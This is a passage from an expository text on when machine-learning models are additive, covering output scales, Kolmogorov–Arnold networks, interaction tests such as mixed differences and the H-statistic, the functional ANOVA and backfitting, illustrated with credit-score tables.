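The left side is the rate at which x2 must change to offset a small change in x1. An additive scale exists only if this rate is the product of a factor that depends only on x1 and a factor that depends only on x2. For positive features and f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, the rate is (1 + x2)/(1 + x1), which splits this way, and log(1 + f) = log(1 + x1) + log(1 + x2). For f = x1 + x2² + x1·x2, the rate is (1 + x2)/(x1 + 2·x2), which does not split, so f is not additive on any scale even though it increases with both features.

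When both features vary continuously and both affect the output, there is also little freedom in choosing the scale. Narens and Luce describe the equivalent theory for products, in which any two representations differ only by a power and a constant factor. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so any two additive scales differ only in their unit and zero point. A model of this kind that is additive in log-odds therefore can't also be additive in probability. Many scales worked for Table B only because it has so few cells.

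These conditions are strict, and psychologists have had difficulty applying them to noisy observations. A fitted model is easier to test because it always returns the same output for the same inputs, and an analyst can query it at any combination of them. But a flexible model may violate double cancellation by only a hundredth of a point, which is too small to matter. A sensible test therefore needs a tolerance, expressed in the units of a particular scale.

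### One coefficient, two people

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) works through the most common case of a scale mismatch. Two people, Alice and Bob, receive risk scores from the same logistic regression, a linear model whose terms add in log-odds. Both learn that one feature has a coefficient of 1.61 and ask what happens if that feature increases by one unit. The increase multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 5, since the natural logarithm of 5 is approximately 1.61.

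| | Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 | +0.257 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 | +0.375 |

If the cut-off for "high risk" is 0.5, only Bob crosses it. Neither he nor Alice could have seen that from the coefficient without doing the conversion.

The model has no interaction terms, but its features interact on the probability scale. Suppose a second feature also has a coefficient of 1.61. Raising either feature by one unit takes Alice's probability from 0.10 to 0.357, and raising both takes it to 0.735. The first increase adds 0.257 and the second adds 0.378. An analyst who looks for interactions in the predicted probabilities will find them in almost any logistic regression with two or more useful features, but they reflect the link function rather than the features.

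The distortion depends on the starting probability. A small change δ in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)·δ, so the same step has about 25 times as much effect at a risk of 0.5 as at 0.01. For rare events, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so terms that add in log-odds approximately multiply the risk, which is reasonably easy to explain to a patient. For example, a coefficient of 1.61 raises a risk of 0.001 to 0.00498, almost exactly five times as high.

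The better scale depends on the decision. A health official planning hospital beds needs numbers of people, which are proportional to differences in probability. The same one-unit increase means about 257 extra cases among a thousand people like Alice and 375 among a thousand like Bob. A lender who only wants to rank applicants or apply a cut-off can use either scale, because converting log-odds to probability preserves order. A curve that rises in log-odds also means a higher probability for everyone, but the size of the increase depends on the person's other features.

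Dervovic and colleagues propose to avoid the conversion by changing the model. Their *linearised additive model* keeps the trained terms but replaces the S-shaped conversion with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

risk = ½ + (total log-odds) / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The line's slope minimizes the squared difference from the original curve. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes an increase of 0.31 in risk for everybody. The paper describes Alice as moving from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56. But the new model also changes their starting risks. By its formula, Alice goes from about 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob from about 0.29 to 0.60, though they remain on the same sides of the cut-off.

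On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising the models barely reduced their ability to rank cases and reduced the accuracy of their probabilities somewhat more, though still only a little. Dervovic and colleagues concluded from a user study that people reason more accurately with the linearised versions. However, the new model is additive on the probability scale only between the limits of 0 and 1. Near those limits, the features interact again. For example, a term worth 0.31 can add only 0.15 to the risk of someone already at 0.85.

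### Changing the variables

A one-to-one transformation of a single feature cannot create or remove an interaction. Converting income from dollars to euros, standardizing it or taking its logarithm changes only the shape of income's curve, because any function of income can also be written as a function of the transformed income. Combining features, however, can create or remove interactions.

The product x1·x2, for example, is not additive in x1 and x2. By the identity that Friedman and Stuetzle used, however, it is additive in the sum s = x1 + x2 and the difference d = x1 − x2:

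x1·x2 = s²/4 − d²/4

Additivity therefore depends on the choice of input variables as well as on the function. The same change of variables can also introduce interactions. The function x1² depends on only one feature, but in the new variables it equals (s² + 2sd + d²)/4, where the 2sd term is an interaction between s and d.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the new variables mean. If x1 and x2 are the incomes of two spouses, s is the household's income and d is the difference between their incomes, and a person could discuss both. If x1 is a patient's age and x2 is a blood test result, their sum is meaningless.

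Credit scoring routinely uses combined variables. Suppose a score falls by one point for each percentage point of debt ratio, defined here as debt divided by annual income. The score is then linear in one variable. If someone's income rises from $40,000 to $50,000 and their debt is $10,000, the ratio falls from 25 to 20 per cent and the score rises by 5 points. With a debt of $20,000, the ratio falls from 50 to 40 per cent and the score rises by 10. Income and debt therefore interact, but the interaction is inside a variable that loan officers already understand, and most would probably want to keep the ratio as an input.

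Combined variables such as the debt-to-income ratio make individual curves harder to read, though. If the model also has a separate curve for income, that curve describes the effect of changing income while the ratio stays fixed, so debt must change in proportion. An applicant who gets a raise while their debt stays the same moves along both curves at once.

At the extreme, an analyst could define a new variable z as the output of the model itself. The model is then additive in z, with a single term whose shape function is a straight line, however complicated the calculation of z is. Nobody would accept that as an interpretation, although it satisfies the formula.

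A slightly less obvious trick works for Table C, whose interaction no change of scale can remove. Count low as 0 and high as 1, and let z = 2·income + debt. The four combinations receive the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the score is a function of the code:

F(0) = 10, F(1) = 20, F(2) = 30, F(3) = 5

The score now has one term in one variable, which is itself the sum of an income term and a debt term. The same trick works for any number of levels. If income and debt are measured in thousands and are whole numbers below 1,000, then z = 1,000·income + debt records both exactly, so 52,007 means an income of 52 and a debt of 7. Every function of the two features is therefore a function of z. If any function could be used to undo a link, every table would qualify as additive. This is also a good reason to require, as Côté and Côté do, that a link function always rise or always fall. F does not meet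 this requirement, because it rises and then falls.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

For features that vary continuously, a single code will not do, since no continuous function can give every point of a square its own number. In the 1950s the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that a few codes are enough. Their work answered a version of a question that David Hilbert had posed in 1900, when he conjectured that the solution of the general equation of degree seven could not be built from continuous functions of two variables. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, every continuous function f of n variables on a cube has the form

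f(x1, ..., xn) = Φ0(z0) + Φ1(z1) + ... + Φ2n(z2n)

where each zq = φq,1(x1) + ... + φq,n(xn)

Each Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. The first line is the formula for an additive model, with the 2n + 1 variables z0 to z2n in place of the original features. So every continuous function of two features is additive in five suitable variables, and every continuous function of ten features in 21. Yaki Sternfeld proved in 1985 that fewer than 2n + 1 variables are not always enough.

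The inner functions φ also do not depend on f. For example, a model of credit default and a model of pneumonia deaths, each with ten features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, can use the same 21 variables and differ only in their outer functions Φ. The formula extends to discontinuous functions, as Vugar Ismailov discusses in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2026), though the outer functions are then generally discontinuous too. Additivity therefore excludes no model if the analyst may choose any variables.

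One proof for two features makes it fairly clear why the z variables are unreadable. The proof divides the unit square into a grid of blocks separated by narrow gaps. The inner functions give each block an address, a number that no other block shares. Because one grid leaves the gaps uncovered, the proof uses five overlapping grids, arranged so that every point lies inside a block in at least three of them. The outer functions assign a value to each address, and the sum of those values approximates f. The proof then repeats the procedure with finer grids to correct the remaining error, which shrinks to zero.

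An address identifies a place without measuring anything about it. Two neighbouring addresses may belong to blocks on opposite sides of the city, just as 41,999 and 42,000 in the income code stand for very different debts. A curve drawn against such a variable would be an ordinary graph, but nobody could learn from it. The functions also can't all be smooth, because Anatoliy Vitushkin showed in 1954 that the result fails if every function must have a continuous derivative. The inner functions can have bounded slopes, which is a much weaker requirement.

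Some researchers had suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem explained what neural networks could compute, since its formula looks like a network with one layer of intermediate values. In *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem is Irrelevant* (1989), Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio objected that the inner functions are too rough to be useful, and that the outer functions depend on f in a way that no fixed set of adjustable parameters can capture. Věra Kůrková replied in *Kolmogorov's Theorem is Relevant* (1991) that practical networks only need to approximate a function. Ordinary network units can approximate both the inner and the outer functions.

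Kůrková's reply is convincing about what networks can compute, but it doesn't help someone interpret a model, because smooth approximations to the inner functions still encode the input as an address. Interpretation requires meaningful intermediate variables, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them. It doesn't rule them out either, since a particular function may have a much simpler decomposition than the universal one, as the product x1·x2 does.

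### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are meant to learn such simpler decompositions from data. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced them in *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2024). A conventional neural network multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve. A KAN applies a separate learned curve on every connection, and its nodes only add the results. Each curve is usually the sum of a fixed basic function and a spline, which consists of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Training adjusts the coefficients of all the curves at once.

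Without a hidden layer, a KAN with one output is an additive model, with one curve per feature. With a single hidden node, it computes Φ(φ1(x1) + ... + φn(xn)), which is a GAM with a link function learned from the data if Φ is always increasing. With several hidden nodes, the output is a sum of curves, one for each learned variable, as in the theorem. Liu and colleagues do not limit the network to 2n + 1 hidden nodes or to one hidden layer, which lets them use smooth curves.

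Their case for interpretability is that a person can look at every curve in the network and simplify it. They penalize unnecessary connections during training, remove nodes that contribute little, and then replace the remaining curves with formulas such as a sine or a square where the match is close. When they trained a KAN on the product of two inputs, the simplified network had two hidden nodes, and its curves were straight lines and parabolas. It computed the product from the identity

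2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

This result is readable, but its hidden variables are x + y and x² + y², where a reader might have expected x + y and x − y. The function is exactly additive in either pair, so two analysts could give different but correct accounts of it, depending on which decomposition training reached. If x and y were the sides of a rectangle, x² + y² would be the squared length of its diagonal, but for most pairs of features it would have no particular meaning.

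A KAN's size also makes it hard to interpret. A KAN with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 21 nodes and one output has 231 curves, while an additive model has ten. Of the 231, 210 only define the hidden variables, which a person has to understand before they can interpret any of the other 21. Pruning can greatly reduce the number of curves when the data come from a short formula. Liu and colleagues aimed mainly at small-scale and scientific problems, where a short formula is at least plausible, but a bank has less reason to expect one to describe its customers.

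Much of the work that followed has changed the family of curves or the field of application. Guo and colleagues used Chebyshev polynomials for fluid mechanics in 2025, while Song and colleagues used wavelets for brain recordings. In a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* (2026), Somvanshi and colleagues describe the original splines as smooth, interpretable and local, meaning that adjusting one stretch of a curve leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers have also found that KANs need a lot of computation and many parameters. A better family of curves may improve accuracy and make each graph easier to look at, but it doesn't give a meaning to the variable on the horizontal axis, and the lack of one is the most likely reason for a KAN to fail as an interpretation. A reasonable check is to write out each hidden variable in terms of the original features, ask a subject expert whether it corresponds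 to anything, and retrain the network to see whether the same variables come back.

### A rule for stating the claim

Analysts should name the output scale and justify the input variables before testing for additivity, because a suitable scale can remove many interactions and suitable variables can remove all of them. Other people can check a claim of additivity only if it specifies both, as in "additive in the log-odds of default, with terms for payment history, debt ratio and age of accounts".

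The output scale and input variables should be fixed before testing for additivity. If an analyst tries twenty scales and fifty combined features until the interactions vanish, the result mostly reflects the length of the search. The scale should come from the decision the model is used for, or from a link function chosen in advance. Each combined variable needs its own justification, such as established use in the field, and a reader should be able to say what it would mean to change that variable while the others stay fixed.

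The three features that made Rudin's rules additive do reasonably well by this standard. "Man aged 18 to 20" is a description anyone can understand and verify. But the resulting score has no separate term for age or sex, so it cannot support any statement about the effect of either one alone. An analyst who wants to make such statements has to test whether the model is additive in age, sex and prior offences, and it fails that test.

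## Testing for interactions and splitting a model into terms

Once an analyst has fixed the output scale and the input variables, testing a model for additivity takes only subtraction. The *mixed difference* of two features compares four outputs, one for each combination of two values:

f(high, high) − f(high, low) − f(low, high) + f(low, low)

For Table A, the bank score without an interaction, this is 40 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 0. For Table B, it is 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20, which means that high income adds 20 more points at high debt than at low debt. The effect of high debt also differs by 20 points between the two incomes, so the interaction belongs to the pair of features rather than to either one.

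### Why zero mixed differences are enough

In an additive model every mixed difference is zero, because each value of each term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The converse also holds. Take a model with three features and choose any case c = (c1, c2, c3) as a reference. If all mixed differences are zero, then changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so

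f(x1, x2, x3) − f(c1, x2, x3) = f(x1, c2, c3) − f(c1, c2, c3)

The right side depends only on x1, so call it h1(x1). By the same reasoning,

f(c1, x2, x3) − f(c1, c2, x3) = h2(x2)

f(c1, c2, x3) − f(c1, c2, c3) = h3(x3)

Add the three lines. On the left, everything cancels except the first output and the last, which leaves

f(x1, x2, x3) = f(c1, c2, c3) + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + h3(x3)

This is the additive form, and the same steps work for any number of features.

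The proof evaluates the model at hybrids such as (x1, c2, c3), which combine values from two cases, so it needs a *product domain*, where every combination of the features' values is possible. Suppose instead that customers with low income have only low or medium debt, those with medium income only medium or high debt, and those with high income only high or low debt. No two income levels share two debt levels, so there are no mixed differences to compute, and any table of outputs for these six combinations passes the test. But the table is additive only if the six outputs, alternately added and subtracted in the order listed, sum to zero, and most tables don't meet this condition.

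Even on a product domain, a complete test has to check every entry in a table that may have billions of entries, because changing any one of them would make an additive table non-additive. Querying a sample can therefore disprove additivity but never prove it. A proof has to come from how the model is built, for example from the fact that every tree in an ensemble splits on only one feature.

### Mixed differences in neural networks

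In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) define two numeric features as interacting if ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 is nonzero over some part of the inputs. This derivative is the rate at which the effect of x1 changes with x2. It equals the mixed difference for two very small steps, divided by both step sizes, and for smooth functions the derivative and mixed-difference tests agree.

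The mixed second derivative can miss interactions in many neural networks. A *ReLU* unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Take f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with both features between 0 and 1. The function is 0 below the line x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 − 1 above it. Both pieces are additive, so the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease, where it doesn't exist. Evaluating it at a million random points will almost certainly give only zeros. Yet the mixed difference over the corners of the square is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which shows that the features interact. The derivative also misses interactions in tree ensembles, because their outputs are constant between splits.

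Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, a single-author preprint, gets round this by comparing points that are far apart. Draw two cases x and x̃ from the data, choose a feature i, and swap its value between them. The residual is

Qi = f(x) − f(x with x̃'s value of i) − f(x̃ with x's value of i) + f(x̃)

Each pair of cases takes four runs of the model. Di Cecco proves that, on a product domain, a model is additive exactly when Qi is zero for every feature and every pair. Qi compares one feature with all the rest together, so an analyst can't tell from a non-zero value which other features it interacts with. To find out, the analyst can change two features at a time and hold the others fixed.

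The average squared residual over many pairs measures the strength of an interaction. Di Cecco measured this in a network that predicts California house prices, before penalizing its interactions. The average was 0.90 for latitude and 0.01 for the number of occupants per household. Prices were in units of $100,000, so the typical residuals were about $95,000 and $10,000.

Comparing distant points, however, can mean evaluating the network on unrealistic inputs. If one house is in San Diego and the other in San Francisco, swapping their latitudes puts one in the Pacific and the other in Nevada, and the residual depends on the network's outputs for both. The swapped cases can therefore fall outside the data, although Di Cecco describes his measure as staying within it because he draws the two original cases from it. Features with a few extreme values also produce extreme swaps, which he thinks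 inflated the averages for rooms and bedrooms.

He also found that training could not reduce the average much below 0.0001, which he attributes to noise in the estimate. That seems wrong. An exactly additive model gives zero for every pair, apart from rounding, so a small positive average means a small interaction remains.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu offer an older summary, which rests on *partial dependence*. To compute the partial dependence on income, set income to one value for every customer, leave their other features alone, average the model's outputs, and repeat for each value of income. The same procedure works for pairs of values. Let F1 and F2 be the results for two features separately and F12 the result for both, each centred to average zero over the data. Then

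H² = Σ (F12 − F1 − F2)² / Σ F12²

where both sums run over the cases. If the two features do not interact, F12 equals F1 + F2 and H is zero. For Table B with equal numbers of customers in each cell, F12 takes the values −20, 0, −10 and 30, F1 is ±15 and F2 is ±10. The sum F1 + F2 misses F12 by 5 points in every cell, so H² = 100/1400, or about 0.07. A second version compares one feature with all the others together, and a third looks for effects that need three features at once.

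In practice the denominator often makes H misleading. When neither feature matters, both sums are close to zero and their ratio can take almost any value. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) computed H for boosted trees trained on simulated data in which x1 and x2 interact. The highest values went to the pairs x8, x9 and x7, x10, although none of these features affects the outcome, and H did not seem to identify the true pair. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes similar false alarms in a random forest, most of which disappeared without the denominator. An analyst can avoid most of these false alarms by following Friedman and Popescu's earlier advice to compute H only for features that matter to the model and, when only influential interactions are of interest, to divide by the variance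 of the whole model.

Sources also disagree about the range of H. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) gives it as 0 to 1, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that H can exceed 1. The 0 to 1 range holds when the features are independent, because H² is then a share of variance, but not always when they are correlated. For f = (x1 − x2)² with standard normal features, H² is 0.5 if the features are independent and 2.5 if their correlation is 0.5, because the correlation makes f vary much less while F1 and F2 vary as much as before. Neither source reports an agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

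H can also miss an interaction. If income and debt reinforce each other for young customers and offset each other by the same amount for old ones, averaging over age cancels the two patterns, and H for income and debt is zero. Taking the mixed difference at a fixed age would show the pattern for that age.

To judge whether interactions found in a model also exist in the world, Friedman and Popescu use a simulation. They fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the cases and add them back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes with no interactions. They then train the full model on these outcomes, compute H, and repeat the process many times. If the original H exceeds nearly all the simulated values, noise is an unlikely explanation. The procedure requires retraining the model, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

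Friedman and Popescu also warn about features that nearly duplicate each other. A model can represent a curved effect of one feature as an interaction between that feature and its near-duplicate, and both forms fit the training data about equally well. Even a very accurate model may therefore contain substantial interactions that the real relationship lacks.

### One model, several sets of curves

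Table B contains an interaction, but that alone does not determine how much of the score is due to it. Here are three ways to write the same table, each starting from 10 points.

| High income adds | High debt adds | Pairwise term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | +20 if both are high |
| 40 | 30 | −20 if at least one is high |
| 30 | 20 | −10 if exactly one is high |

All three give 10, 30, 20 and 60. But a reader would conclude from the first row that income is worth 20 points and the two features reinforce each other, and from the second that income is worth 40 points and the features partly substitute for each other. Another choice of pairwise term could even make the income curve slope downwards.

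Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that the logical operations AND, OR and XOR (exactly one of two) are the same interaction combined with different one-variable terms. They think this ambiguity misled Wright, Ziegler and König, who had simulated the effects of pairs of genetic variants in several ways, including "interaction only" and "synergistic" versions. The results seemed to suggest that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the simulations in a common form and found that these two versions contained equally strong interactions, but the one-variable effects were three times as strong in the synergistic version. The forests had done better when the one-variable effects were strong.

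### The functional ANOVA

The usual common form is the *functional ANOVA*, named after the analysis of variance. It gives the one-variable terms as much of the function as they can hold and leaves only the remainder to the pairwise term. When the features are independent, each term is an average minus the simpler terms:

- f0 is the average output.
- f1(x1) is the average output at that value of x1, minus f0.
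- f2(x2) is the average output at that value of x2, minus f0.
- f12(x1, x2) is f(x1, x2) − f0 − f1(x1) − f2(x2).

With equal numbers of customers in each cell of Table B, the average is 30. Low-income customers average 15 and high-income customers 45, so the income term is −15 or +15. The debt term is −10 or +10. Adding these terms to the average gives 5, 35, 25 and 55. The interaction term is the remaining difference from the table, which is +5 when income and debt are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise.

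The variances of the terms add up because the interaction term averages to zero at each income and at each level of debt. At any fixed income, f1 is constant and f12 averages to zero over debt, so their product also averages to zero and the two terms are uncorrelated. The other pairs of terms are uncorrelated for similar reasons. Income therefore contributes 225 to the variance of Table B, debt 100 and the interaction 25, for a total of 350. The interaction's share is 25/350, or 7.1 per cent. Statisticians call such shares Sobol indices. No additive score comes closer to Table B, on average, than f0 + f1 + f2, which is off by 5 points everywhere.

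A share of variance depends on the customers as well as on the function. Suppose that 90 per cent of customers have high income and, independently, 90 per cent have high debt.

| | Half high on each | 90 per cent high on each |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 30 | 53.2 |
| Income term: low, high | −15, +15 | −34.2, +3.8 |
| Debt term: low, high | −10, +10 | −25.2, +2.8 |
| Interaction, both low | +5 | +16.2 |
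| Interaction, one high | −5 | −1.8 |
| Interaction, both high | +5 | +0.2 |
| Interaction variance / total | 25 / 350 | 3.24 / 203.76 |
| Interaction share | 7.1% | 1.6% |

Both columns use the same score, which has a mixed difference of 20 points. For two independent yes-or-no features, the variance of the interaction is the squared mixed difference times p(1 − p)·q(1 − q), where p and q are the proportions with high values. This variance shrinks as either proportion approaches 0 or 1, so a figure for the interaction's share of the variance is incomplete without a description of the population.

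With more features, the decomposition adds terms for triples, quadruples and so on, up to 1,024 terms for ten features. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, point out that many models consist of small pieces, which makes an exact calculation practical. Their example is a model with two trees, one using two features and the other three. Treating the model as a single function of five features requires 31 averages, while treating each tree separately requires ten.

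Higher-order terms can matter a lot. Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a model of hourly bicycle rentals and found that whether a day was a working day had no effect by itself, so a plot of its one-variable term would be flat. But the feature interacted strongly with the hour, since people rented more bicycles in the morning on working days and fewer around noon and at night.

Lengerich and colleagues compute the functional ANOVA for a finished model by *purification*, which moves averages out of the pairwise term and into the simpler terms. In the version of Table B with a pairwise term of 20 points when both features are high, and with equal weights, the pairwise term averages 10 at high income, so the algorithm moves 10 points to the income term. The pairwise term now averages −5 at low debt and +5 at high debt, so the algorithm moves those amounts to the debt term. This leaves the pattern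 of +5 and −5 above. Centring the income and debt terms then raises the intercept from 10 to 30. No prediction changes at any step. If the features are correlated, adjusting for debt changes the averages for income, so the algorithm repeats the two moves until nothing is left to move, though in simulations the first pass moved almost everything.

Purification applies exactly to tree models, and on real data it changed some conclusions. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees to imitate the COMPAS court score. Many of the one-variable effects read directly from the trees had the opposite sign from those in other models, and purification made them much more consistent. In a model of house prices, the raw term for latitude and longitude placed California's most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. In their GA2M model of deaths in intensive care,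 purification hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Evidently, fitting the one-variable curves first, as GA2M does, does not guarantee that the pairwise terms are free of one-variable effects.

### When features are correlated

Now suppose that income and debt are positively correlated, so that 40 per cent of the bank's customers are low on both, 40 per cent are high on both, and 10 per cent fall in each remaining cell. The variance of Table B is now 521. Income terms of ±15 and debt terms of ±10 still have variances of 225 and 100, and the interaction contributes 16. The remaining 180, about a third of the total, comes from the covariance of the income and debt terms. It belongs to neither term alone, so the variance no longer divides neatly between the features.

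Averages also become suspect when they include model outputs for unrealistic inputs. Computing partial dependence on latitude, for example, moves every house in California north and south while keeping its longitude, which places some houses in the sea, where the model had no data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that the H-statistic has the same problem because it is calculated from partial dependences. In the random forest experiment described earlier, two correlated features appeared to interact moderately even after the denominator was removed, although the data contained no such interaction.

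When the features are perfectly correlated, the terms are not unique. If every customer is either low on both features or high on both, the only observed scores are 10 and 60. The 50-point difference could be attributed to income, debt, or any mixture of the two, and it is impossible to determine which from this population's data. Near-perfect correlation causes concurvity for the same reason.

Giles Hooker proposed a remedy in *Generalized functional ANOVA diagnostics for high-dimensional functions of dependent variables* (2007). As Lengerich and colleagues explain, his version weights each combination of feature values by how common it is, so combinations that never occur cannot influence the result. It requires a pairwise term to be uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, but allows the one-variable terms to correlate with each other. The terms are unique as long as the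 feature distribution is not degenerate, as it would be under perfect correlation. Hooker calculated them by fitting a fixed set of basis functions, whereas purification works directly on the pieces of a tree model.

Hiabu and colleagues choose a different condition, which makes every one-variable term equal to the partial dependence minus the average output. Exactly one decomposition satisfies this condition, even when features are strongly correlated. However, its terms need not average to zero, and they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of feature values. Here are both decompositions of Table B for the correlated customers.

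| Term | Weighted by the joint distribution | From partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33 | 33 |
| Income: low, high | −15, +15 | −18, +12 |
| Debt: low, high | −10, +10 | −13, +7 |
| Interaction, both low or both high | +2 | +8 |
| Interaction, one high | −8 | −2 |

In this small table, high income adds 30 points under both methods, and the one-variable terms differ only by constants. With numeric features, the terms can also differ in shape. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with features of mean 0, variance 1 and, in one case, correlation 0.3. In that case, their term for x1 is the straight line x1 − 0.6. If the features are normally distributed, Hooker's condition gives approximately x1 + 0.55·(x1² − 1), a parabola that falls until x1 reaches about −0.9 and then rises. Both terms are correct. They differ because the product of x1 and x2 behaves partly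 like a square when the two tend to rise together, and Hooker's condition moves that part into the one-variable terms.

The choice should depend on the question. Weighting by the joint distribution shows how much of the variation among actual customers requires a pairwise term, while partial dependence shows what the model would do, on average, if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

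Hiabu and colleagues give an example in which partial dependence is clearly better suited. They simulated salaries that paid 1 unit per weekly hour plus 20 units for men, who worked 40 hours on average while women worked 30. Their model predicted a median gap of 29.8 between men and women. Retraining the model without sex as a feature left the gap unchanged, because the model could infer sex from hours. Removing every term that involved sex from the original model's decomposition reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains. This approach assumes that sex affects working hours and not the reverse. That is plausible here, but for other features the direction of the effect is often unknown.

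Both methods still require choosing a distribution. Lengerich and colleagues tried one that treats all combinations as equally common, one that uses their frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In the models of COMPAS, the strength of the one-variable effects varied significantly with this choice. The researchers consider the true distribution correct but acknowledge that it is seldom known.

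Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, are more sceptical of this approach. They object that a partial dependence plot gives no information about a feature's interactions, and that averaging over unlikely combinations of feature values can create spurious patterns. Their own model is a sum of products of one-variable functions. For a single product, partial dependence recovers each factor up to a constant. Their objections are a good argument against interpreting a model with strong interactions from its one-variable terms alone. They are weaker against a decomposition that also shows the pairwise terms, at least when there are few of them.

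### What a small interaction share allows

For independent features, the variance of the interactions, V, equals the mean squared error from replacing the model with its additive part. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most V/t² of the cases can have an error of t or more. When 90 per cent of customers are high on each feature, V is 3.24, so at most 3.24 per cent of them can have an error of 10 points or more. That is accurate enough for many purposes, such as forecasting the average score of next month's applicants.

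But those errors can fall on the same people every time. In this population, 1 per cent of customers have both low income and low debt. Their score is 10, while the additive part gives 53.2 − 34.2 − 25.2 = −6.2. The error of 16.2 points is larger than the score. If the bank has a million customers, this error affects 10,000 of them, even though the interaction accounts for only 1.6 per cent of the variance. If the bank starts advertising to people with low incomes, the interaction's share of the variance will rise without any change to the model.

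Suppose that two drugs each raise the risk of a complication by 10 percentage points, and that taking both adds a further 50 points beyond the two separate effects. If 1 per cent of patients take each drug, independently of the other, one patient in 10,000 takes both. If age and other features move the risk up and down by about 10 points, the interaction accounts for roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the variance. That figure is accurate, but a doctor who ignored the interaction because of it would endanger the patients who take both drugs.

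Random sampling would probably miss this interaction as well. A swap between two patients reveals it only if they differ on both drugs, which happens in about four pairs out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random pairs therefore has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. The analyst should also query combinations that are dangerous or in which an expert expects an interaction. If the training data contain few such patients, finding no interaction is only weak reassurance, because the model may have had too little data to learn it.

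Many analysts train one model with interactions and one without, rather than computing a mixed difference or a variance share. If the two models are nearly equally accurate, they conclude that no interaction is necessary. Chen and Ye state this as a rule with a tolerance for the difference in accuracy, and add that both models must satisfy any monotonicity requirements. Without that condition, an additive model can pass the test despite errors like the one it makes for their example borrower, who has one payment delay of each kind.

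Chen and Ye also prove that such requirements can rule out a useful additive model regardless of the data. Suppose a score for the risk of reoffending must never fall with an extra offence, and must always rise at least as much for an extra felony as for an extra misdemeanour. If the felony curve levels off, so that one more felony adds nothing beyond some number, then one more misdemeanour can add nothing there either. In an additive model, the effect of a misdemeanour is the same at every felony count, so misdemeanours cannot affect the score at all. In a model with an interaction, they could raise the score for people with few felonies but not for people with many. People with that many felonies may be so rare that the interaction accounts for a negligible share of the variance.

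## Fitting an additive model and measuring what it costs in accuracy

A model with interactions may predict better than an additive one because the interactions matter or because the analyst fitted the additive model badly. Di Cecco fitted an exactly additive model to California house prices in four ways and got mean squared errors between 0.338 and 0.388, compared with 0.282 for his unrestricted network. Any estimate of the accuracy lost by requiring additivity therefore depends partly on the fitting method.

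### Backfitting

Fitting an additive model is difficult because features are correlated. In Table A, high income adds 20 points and high debt adds 10. Suppose again that 40 per cent of customers are low on both features, 40 per cent are high on both, and 10 per cent fall in each remaining cell. High-income customers then score on average 26 points more than low-income customers, rather than 20, because they also tend to have more debt. Similarly, high-debt customers score on average 22 points more than low-debt customers, rather than 10. If an analyst estimated the two curves separately and added them up, each curve would include part of the other feature's effect, and the model would predict 49 for a customer who is high on both, whose actual score is 40.

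Backfitting avoids the double counting by fitting each curve to what the others leave unexplained:

1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. From each outcome, subtract the intercept and every curve except income's. The remainder is the *partial residual* for income.
3. Replace income's curve with a smooth curve through these partial residuals, and centre it.
4. Do the same for each other feature in turn, then repeat the whole cycle until the curves stop changing.

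For the bank's customers, the estimates converge quickly.

| | High income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| After one cycle | 26.0 | 6.4 |
| After two cycles | 22.2 | 8.7 |
| After three cycles | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| Limit | 20 | 10 |

The correlation between income and debt is 0.6 here, so each backfitting cycle removes 64 per cent of the remaining error. If the correlation were 0.95, a cycle would remove only about 10 per cent. Backfitting is therefore slow when features nearly duplicate each other.

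Di Cecco tried both approaches on the house prices, using a small one-input network for each smooth curve. When he trained the networks separately and combined them linearly, the error was 0.499, barely better than linear regression. Backfitting the same kind of network reduced the error to 0.380 after 40 cycles.

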